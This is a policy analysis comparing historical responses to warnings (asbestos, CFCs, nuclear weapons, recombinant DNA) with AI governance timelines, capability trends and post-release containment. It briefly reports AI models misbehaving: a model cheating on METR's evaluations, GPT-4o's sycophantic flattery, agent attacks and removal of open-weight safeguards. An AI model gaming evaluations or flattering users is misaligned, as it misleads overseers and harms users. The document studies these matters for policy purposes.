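Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, blame part of the delay on the "latency lacuna". The diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and by then the factories are usually cleaner. Managers can therefore always say that current conditions are safe, and nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Murray's remark to the inquiry was an early example of this argument.

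By the late 1990s asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected it to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected there between 1969 and 2030. The estimate is fair to the officials of the time, even though Greenpeace is a campaign group, because experts already agreed by 1965 that asbestos was linked to mesothelioma.

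### Nuclear weapons

On 11 June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists on the US atomic bomb project, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because the basic science was widely known, and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. Five days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

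Franck's committee was right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China had done so by 1964. A US plan for international control failed in 1946 because the United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place, while the Soviet Union insisted that the bombs go first. Apart from a treaty covering Antarctica, the first binding international limit was a 1963 ban on most kinds of nuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

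By then it was far too late to prevent an arms race, but governments could still slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The treaty deserves some credit, as do US promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own.

### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists' warnings got the quickest response, largely because the biologists wrote the response themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They published a letter of warning in the journal Science in 1973, and in July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

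About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which scientists had to follow to receive its funding. Companies followed them voluntarily. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

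The epidemic that Berg's colleagues feared never came. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, and in 1982 US regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria. The precautions were the kind of decision Collingridge favoured, because the biologists could easily undo them once they learned more. But the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and in those same years the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that would use the new techniques to make them.

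| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Effective control | Harm in between | Could the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977 or 1978 (US aerosols); 1987 treaty | 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 elsewhere | Thinner ozone layer, extra skin cancers | The ozone layer is recovering over decades; the cancers are permanent |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931, barely enforced | 1999 | About 3,000 deaths a year by the late 1990s | No |
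| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 (tests); 1970 (spread) | Partial | Two cities destroyed, five nuclear powers by 1964 | States can dismantle warheads but cannot withdraw the knowledge |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, for NIH-funded work | 1976 | None known | No harm to reverse; nobody could have recalled an escaped organism |

### Why some governments moved faster

Governments had almost every advantage in acting on ozone loss. Scientists could measure it, a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest expected to profit from the replacement. Four cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, but the exceptions offer some evidence.

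Measurable harm was not enough by itself to make governments act. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but the arms race began anyway because the governments that would have had to accept control wanted the weapons. The United States, by contrast, banned CFC aerosols years before anyone had measured a hole in the ozone layer. It could act on a prediction because people could easily do without the product.

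A substitute doesn't help if the industry is unwilling to sell it. Some US oil refineries were already using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s, and Gee and Greenberg say that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, but asbestos cartels tried to stop their spread. Similarly, US companies introduced leaded petrol in the 1920s even though an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts considered it cleaner. The rest of the world then adopted leaded petrol too.

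Scientists inside government made less difference than one might expect. Deane was a government inspector, but the Factory Department still found insufficient evidence to act in 1912 and 1917. Franck's committee worked on a government project. Both had access and expertise but no power over the decisions. But scientists at the NIH could attach conditions to grants, so an agreement among biologists became an enforceable rule within sixteen months.

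Organised opposition probably did the most damage where industry also controlled the research. For several decades after 1925, industry and scientists it paid did nearly all the research on leaded petrol. Independent researchers did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that the lead levels industry called normal were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. US beryllium producers hired "product defence" consultants to dispute evidence that the legal exposure limit was too high. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

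National temperament seems to explain little about how long governments took to act. *Application of the Precautionary Principle* cites a comparison of 100 risks in which neither the EU nor the United States was consistently more cautious.

The fastest response in the agency's reports took one day. On 7 September 1854 the physician John Snow advised the authorities in London to disable a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak, and they removed its handle the next day. Most medical experts rejected his theory, and the outbreak was already fading. But the authorities had the power to act, and if Snow had been wrong, residents would only have had to fetch water elsewhere. A government can act quickly on weak evidence when the measure is cheap, reversible and already within its powers.

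### How many alarms were false

Every case in the 2001 volume was a "false negative", a real danger that governments had treated as harmless. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they considered suitable. To fill this gap, the 2013 volume included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or baseless scares. They found that only four were genuine false alarms. The count builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

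All four cases are American. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccinations caused some deaths. The government also required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. It was slow to permit the irradiation of food, and it had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

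The low rate of false alarms, four out of 88, depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Another third did not count as false because the evidence was still unsettled. They also excluded scares that led to no regulation. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it leaves out false warnings such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

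So the study does not show that 95% of warnings are right. Among only the cases classified as real risks or false alarms, real risks outnumber false alarms by about seven to one, which is striking because critics of regulation supplied most of the list. But the list was not a random sample, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might have classified the cases differently.

Hansen and Tickner are less convincing when they suggest that the effects of a false alarm may be shorter-lived than those of a missed danger, because governments can quickly notice that they have over-regulated. Officials did recognise the swine flu mistake soon after the flu season, but the saccharin warning labels that Congress ordered in 1977 stayed until 2000. Nuclear power may be another counterexample. Critics argue that fear of accidents stopped the building of US reactors after 1979 and left the country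 more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs had already reduced orders, and that accidents and waste are real hazards. Both points are true, but the response to a real hazard can still do more harm than good, and their method was not designed to detect that.

### How far the record applies to AI

The agency chose most of its cases because the harm had already happened, so the cases cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is. Estimating that would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they turned out. The record also could not include a warning of human extinction that came true. The cases are much better evidence of how long governments take to act on a warning, though the selection favours slow responses because a danger that officials dealt with promptly seldom becomes a famous scandal.

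The position of industry is also different. Asbestos and lead companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas Amodei says that Anthropic's might be. A warning against one's own interest usually deserves extra weight, but this one may not be entirely against his interest, because talk of dangerous power also advertises the product, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the limits, and they were still right. A company's motives are weak evidence about whether a danger is real, but they are a good reason to examine the details of the rules it proposes. Such motives also cannot explain Hinton's warnings, since he left Google to make them.

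The parallel with DuPont is limited because its customers could buy another gas that did the same job, whereas nobody yet sells a safe replacement with the same abilities as a frontier model. Users would therefore lose more from a limit on frontier AI than refrigerator owners lost from the CFC ban, and AI companies have less reason than DuPont did to welcome such a limit.

AI differs from the earlier cases most in its speed. The biologists took 23 months to get from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines, even with an existing agency to work through and almost no industry opposing them. Amodei has forecast a dangerous swarm in 6 to 12 months. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* had already noted in 2013 that societies were adopting technology faster while acting more slowly on complex problems. Speed helps in one respect, because people noticed the attack on Hugging Face the same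 year, whereas mesothelioma takes decades to appear. But it also reverses the latency lacuna, in which evidence of past harm from asbestos always looked out of date because factories had become cleaner. As AI models become more capable, evidence of past safety really does go out of date.

Finally, nobody has an agreed way to measure the danger from AI. Doctors can test blood for lead and physicists can measure ozone, but no instrument shows how close an AI system is to escaping control. The ozone negotiators did not need to agree on how much ozone the world would lose, because they could limit the tonnes of CFCs that companies produced. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power that developers use in training, which officials can count. It is a poorer guide, because a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage every year, while developers keep learning to build more capable models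 with the same amount of computing.

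## How fast AI is advancing and how long governments need

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, the evaluation group that Benton joined after leaving Anthropic. It is a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Laws set their deadlines in days, so we can calculate how much the time horizon grows while a government puts a law into effect.

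### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of its tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance at a task that takes a person two hours. It usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person did, so the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended.

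METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 12 hours. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

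METR then began to have trouble measuring new models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

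On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time for time horizons as four months, close to the 131 days METR calculated in January. That rate is better established than any single figure for the newest models.

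METR's tasks are better defined than most work, with full instructions and results that a computer can check. In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on these. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

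Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the lag may be lengthening.

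The tidy tasks may be the relevant ones for a government worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Naam's criticism matters more for forecasts that AI will soon run whole companies or research programmes.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, an early stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The higher the probability it gives to the fragment that comes next, the lower its loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

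In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its best model gave to the right fragment rose by 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year after.

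gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the steep line as OpenAI catching up rather than AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. Spreading the fitted decline evenly over those two years and the nine months since gives roughly 0.06 a year, still between two and three times the earlier rate. Catching up therefore probably explains much of the jump, but perhaps not all of it.

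METR had more direct evidence about Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's work on research probably caused most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so officials who read the published version have to take its central conclusion on trust.

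Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on some measures sped up around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, but continued at a steady rate on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained their models for such conditions.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture anything a model learns in later training, including much of its skill as an agent, and no formula can use the loss to calculate whether a model is able to make a weapon or break into a network. Neither loss nor the time horizon measures a model's goals or the strength of its safeguards. Both are also measured on one model at a time, whereas hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

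### How long governments have taken

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose models, and it took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce the Act's rules on those models.

| Date | Stage of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with no specific duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agree on a text that covers them |
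| March and May 2024 | The Parliament and then the member states approve it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes a code of practice for developers, two months late |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

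Counting five years is slightly unfair to the EU, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating. But 32 months still passed between the political agreement and the start of enforcement. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would double about seven times in that period.

The dates can also slip. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the main deadline for these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. They did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

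Testing institutes were much quicker to set up. The UK government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) that November, and published its first test results in May 2024. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and published its first pre-release test, done jointly with the UK institute, that November. Each country took about a year, or three doublings, to go from announcement to published results. They could move that fast because neither waited for a new law, but without one, neither institute could compel a company to cooperate.

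### A response-time sum

Suppose the US Congress enacts a law on 1 March 2027 with the same deadlines as the *FRONTIER Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules. Large developers would have a year to publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator within a year of the department licensing the first one. The table shows how many times the time horizon would double by each deadline, with the resulting growth in brackets.

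| Stage | Deadline | Days after enactment | Doublings at one per 131 days | Doublings if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government rules | 28 August 2027 | 180 | 1.4 (2.6 times) | 0.7 (1.6 times) |
| Company frameworks | 1 March 2028 | 366 | 2.8 (6.9 times) | 1.4 (2.6 times) |
| Outside evaluators hired, if licensing starts the day the rules appear | 28 August 2028 | 546 | 4.2 (18 times) | 2.1 (4.2 times) |

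By the time the companies had to publish their frameworks, the best models could handle tasks about seven times as long as on the day of enactment. If the rate of growth halved, they could handle tasks less than three times as long. If the faster trend since 2024 continued, with a doubling every 89 days, they could handle tasks about 17 times as long after the same year. The last row of the table is optimistic, because the deadline would slip to early 2029 if the department took six months to license its first evaluator.

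The rules would then need updating as AI advances. The bill requires the department to review them at least once a year and, at least every two years, to review the thresholds that define which models and companies the bill covers. Two years is between five and six doublings at the 131-day rate, and any change to a threshold would not take effect for another 180 days.

All this time is counted only from the law's enactment. On 1 March 2027 the 2023 statement on extinction will be 45 months old, so most of the response time will have gone to deciding whether to have a law. Cutting the rule-writing period from 180 days to 90 would save 0.7 of a doubling at the current rate, while passing the same law a year earlier would have saved 2.8 doublings.

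Danger does not necessarily double when the time horizon does, because a model may already be able to do something harmful or may need several more doublings before it can. But the calculation does show that rules based on the abilities of the models on sale in March 2027 would be out of date before companies had to follow them. This is a reason to prefer rules that set a procedure for testing each new model.

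### What Anthropic's six-week delay buys

If governments cannot act faster, developers could slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had done so. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's announcement, which is excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

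The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is about 2% of one doubling. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the project's model slightly understates the effect.

The figure is so low because Anthropic has postponed only one training run and is continuing its research. Its staff and existing models can use the six weeks to find better training methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one planned for November. Progress depends mainly on how quickly such improvements accumulate, and postponing a run barely affects that. The estimate might be higher if it accounted for other changes at the company. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant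 number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Restricting the models that do the research has more effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop its successors. Lifland calculates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the waits began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four.

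Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. This is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for, because researchers would keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the one under review. All of these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so their relative size is more informative than the exact number of days.

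Competition limits how much any one company can slow AI development. If Anthropic stopped its research, its US rivals could catch up within months, and Amodei estimates that the leading Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

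Two extra months would cover a third of the 180 days the Commerce Department would have to write its rules. The six-week delay hardly helps with the rule-writing, but Amodei said it was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend. Six weeks may be enough for useful progress on security.

### What experts expect, and how well they have predicted

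In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the gap of nearly 70 years shows how much the answers depended on wording.

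The median researcher in the survey gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. When the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause, the median rose to 10%, although this narrower event should be less likely.

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is higher than these medians suggest, because the survey questions also counted permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. As head of a safety research team at Anthropic, he sees evidence that outsiders cannot, but he also chose that job because he takes the danger seriously. His figure is an informed personal judgment, and averaging it with the survey results would make little sense.

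In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, set up a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy to question repeatedly. On average they gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble the institute's "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years' worth of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions each with a million-dollar prize. gw mentions in passing that an OpenAI model had already solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow by November 2026.

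Other forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding prediction records, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reviews a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By February it was already around 12 hours.

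These examples come mostly from mathematics and software, where a computer or an examiner can check the answer. Evidence from real work is more mixed, and two writers reach opposite judgments of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons are more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report internally. Mowshowitz says AI research is speeding up several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Both can be right, because a model that often fails at long assignments may still save a researcher a lot of time on short ones.

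In the 2022 tournament, the specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. When the institute scored the short-term questions three years later, it found almost no relation between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they saw. A government therefore cannot settle the disagreement by trusting whoever has the best short-term record, but it can reasonably plan for AI to pass checkable tests sooner than most experts expect.

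## What can still be withdrawn or contained after release

Governments write rules more slowly than AI improves, so many rules will take effect after the models that prompted them are in use. By then, the options for withdrawing or containing a model depend mainly on whether it is hosted or open-weight. An AI agent can also do damage that remains after it is switched off.

### Hosted models

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within about five days. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and staff spent the next two days monitoring how people used it. By 27 April they could see that something was wrong.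 Late that night they limited the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore needed about three days to notice the fault and about one to undo it. It could also have caught the fault before release. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests looked good and a small trial group liked the new version, but no test that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

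Flattery is easy to discover because millions of people see it and some of them complain. If a model occasionally gave a criminal useful advice, only the criminal would see the answer, and he would have no reason to complain. The company would have to find such cases by monitoring, and it probably couldn't do so much faster than the three days it took to notice the flattery.

The rollback was also easy because the update was only a few days old and users had hardly got used to it. Retiring GPT-4o altogether was harder. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to the older model protested. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A regulator that orders a company to withdraw a popular model should expect at least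 as much resistance, especially if people use the model for their work.

Governments can sometimes get a hosted model changed quickly. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. No regulator had completed an investigation by then, so the prospect of fines and lost markets seems to have been enough. The change did not remove the images that people had already saved and shared.

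Competitors can also permanently copy some of a hosted model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. In a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees write that major Chinese developers did this to American models through fraudulent accounts. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, Kimi K3 would keep the abilities it gained from Fable even if Anthropic shut Fable down.

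### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no server to switch off and no list of the people who have copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only adjusts the weights that users download, and users can adjust them again with further training. The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

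That model came from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the model could build complete cyberattack programs, known as exploits, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Restricting Mythos Preview, a hosted model, was still worthwhile because it gave defenders those five months to find and repair weaknesses in their software, but it could not keep the ability out of circulation any longer.

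How much time a restriction gains depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true frontier is further ahead.

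The gap is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as well on a set of cybersecurity tests as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous new ability in a hosted model should therefore plan on having about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

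### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot used some of that control in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

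| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. A model that can find a flaw in order to repair it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with extensive further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so leaving material out of the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned.

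Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded on its own test, since the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. But an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. Removing dangerous material protects the public much better if every leading open-weight developer does it, because the least careful of them determines the level of risk.

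Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model from 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Until then, it could still have changed or withdrawn the model. Other developers could easily copy this arrangement, and a longer interval would give outside testers more time. Twelve days would have been more than enough to catch a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which took three days to notice, but a rare or well-hidden fault could easily take longer to appear.

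### Hosting services and defences in society

People who use the largest open-weight models tend to rent access from a company that runs the model for them, because the models are too large for most home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The companies that rent out access can check who their customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts, much as OpenAI can.

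Moonshot has some influence over these companies through its licence. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, larger businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies that use the model only internally need not. The licence would not stop a criminal group with its own servers, because it binds only people who are willing to obey it or whom Moonshot can sue.

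Hosting controls also weaken as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. After that, people no longer need a hosting company to get that level of performance.

When a released model can't be withdrawn, the remaining defences lie outside it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 worked out from such fixes which flaws they repaired, and wrote working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but browser makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. They and other companies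 can also use the same model to look for flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

It is hard to say how well society is coping so far. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October, using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data in which the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June. Four months is a short period, and the total can stay flat even if a few attacks are much more serious. Still, the figures are some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can absorb a good deal.

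A government could also forbid developers from publishing the weights of future models. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla advocates open models and welcomed the decision. A US ban would have done little to reduce hacking, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

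### How a restricted ability becomes cheap

Some abilities are at first too expensive for most people to use, but that protection does not last. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% every three months, or about 13-fold in a year.

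The main example is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

This estimate covers the cost of using a trained model, not the cost of training one, so it does not mean that a criminal gang will soon be able to build its own frontier model. Most of the 13-fold fall in cost in the example came from a newer model that could do the same work more cheaply, rather than from a fall in the price of o3 itself. A restricted ability becomes cheap in this way only if developers keep releasing more efficient models that have it, so governments have some influence over the price even after the first release.

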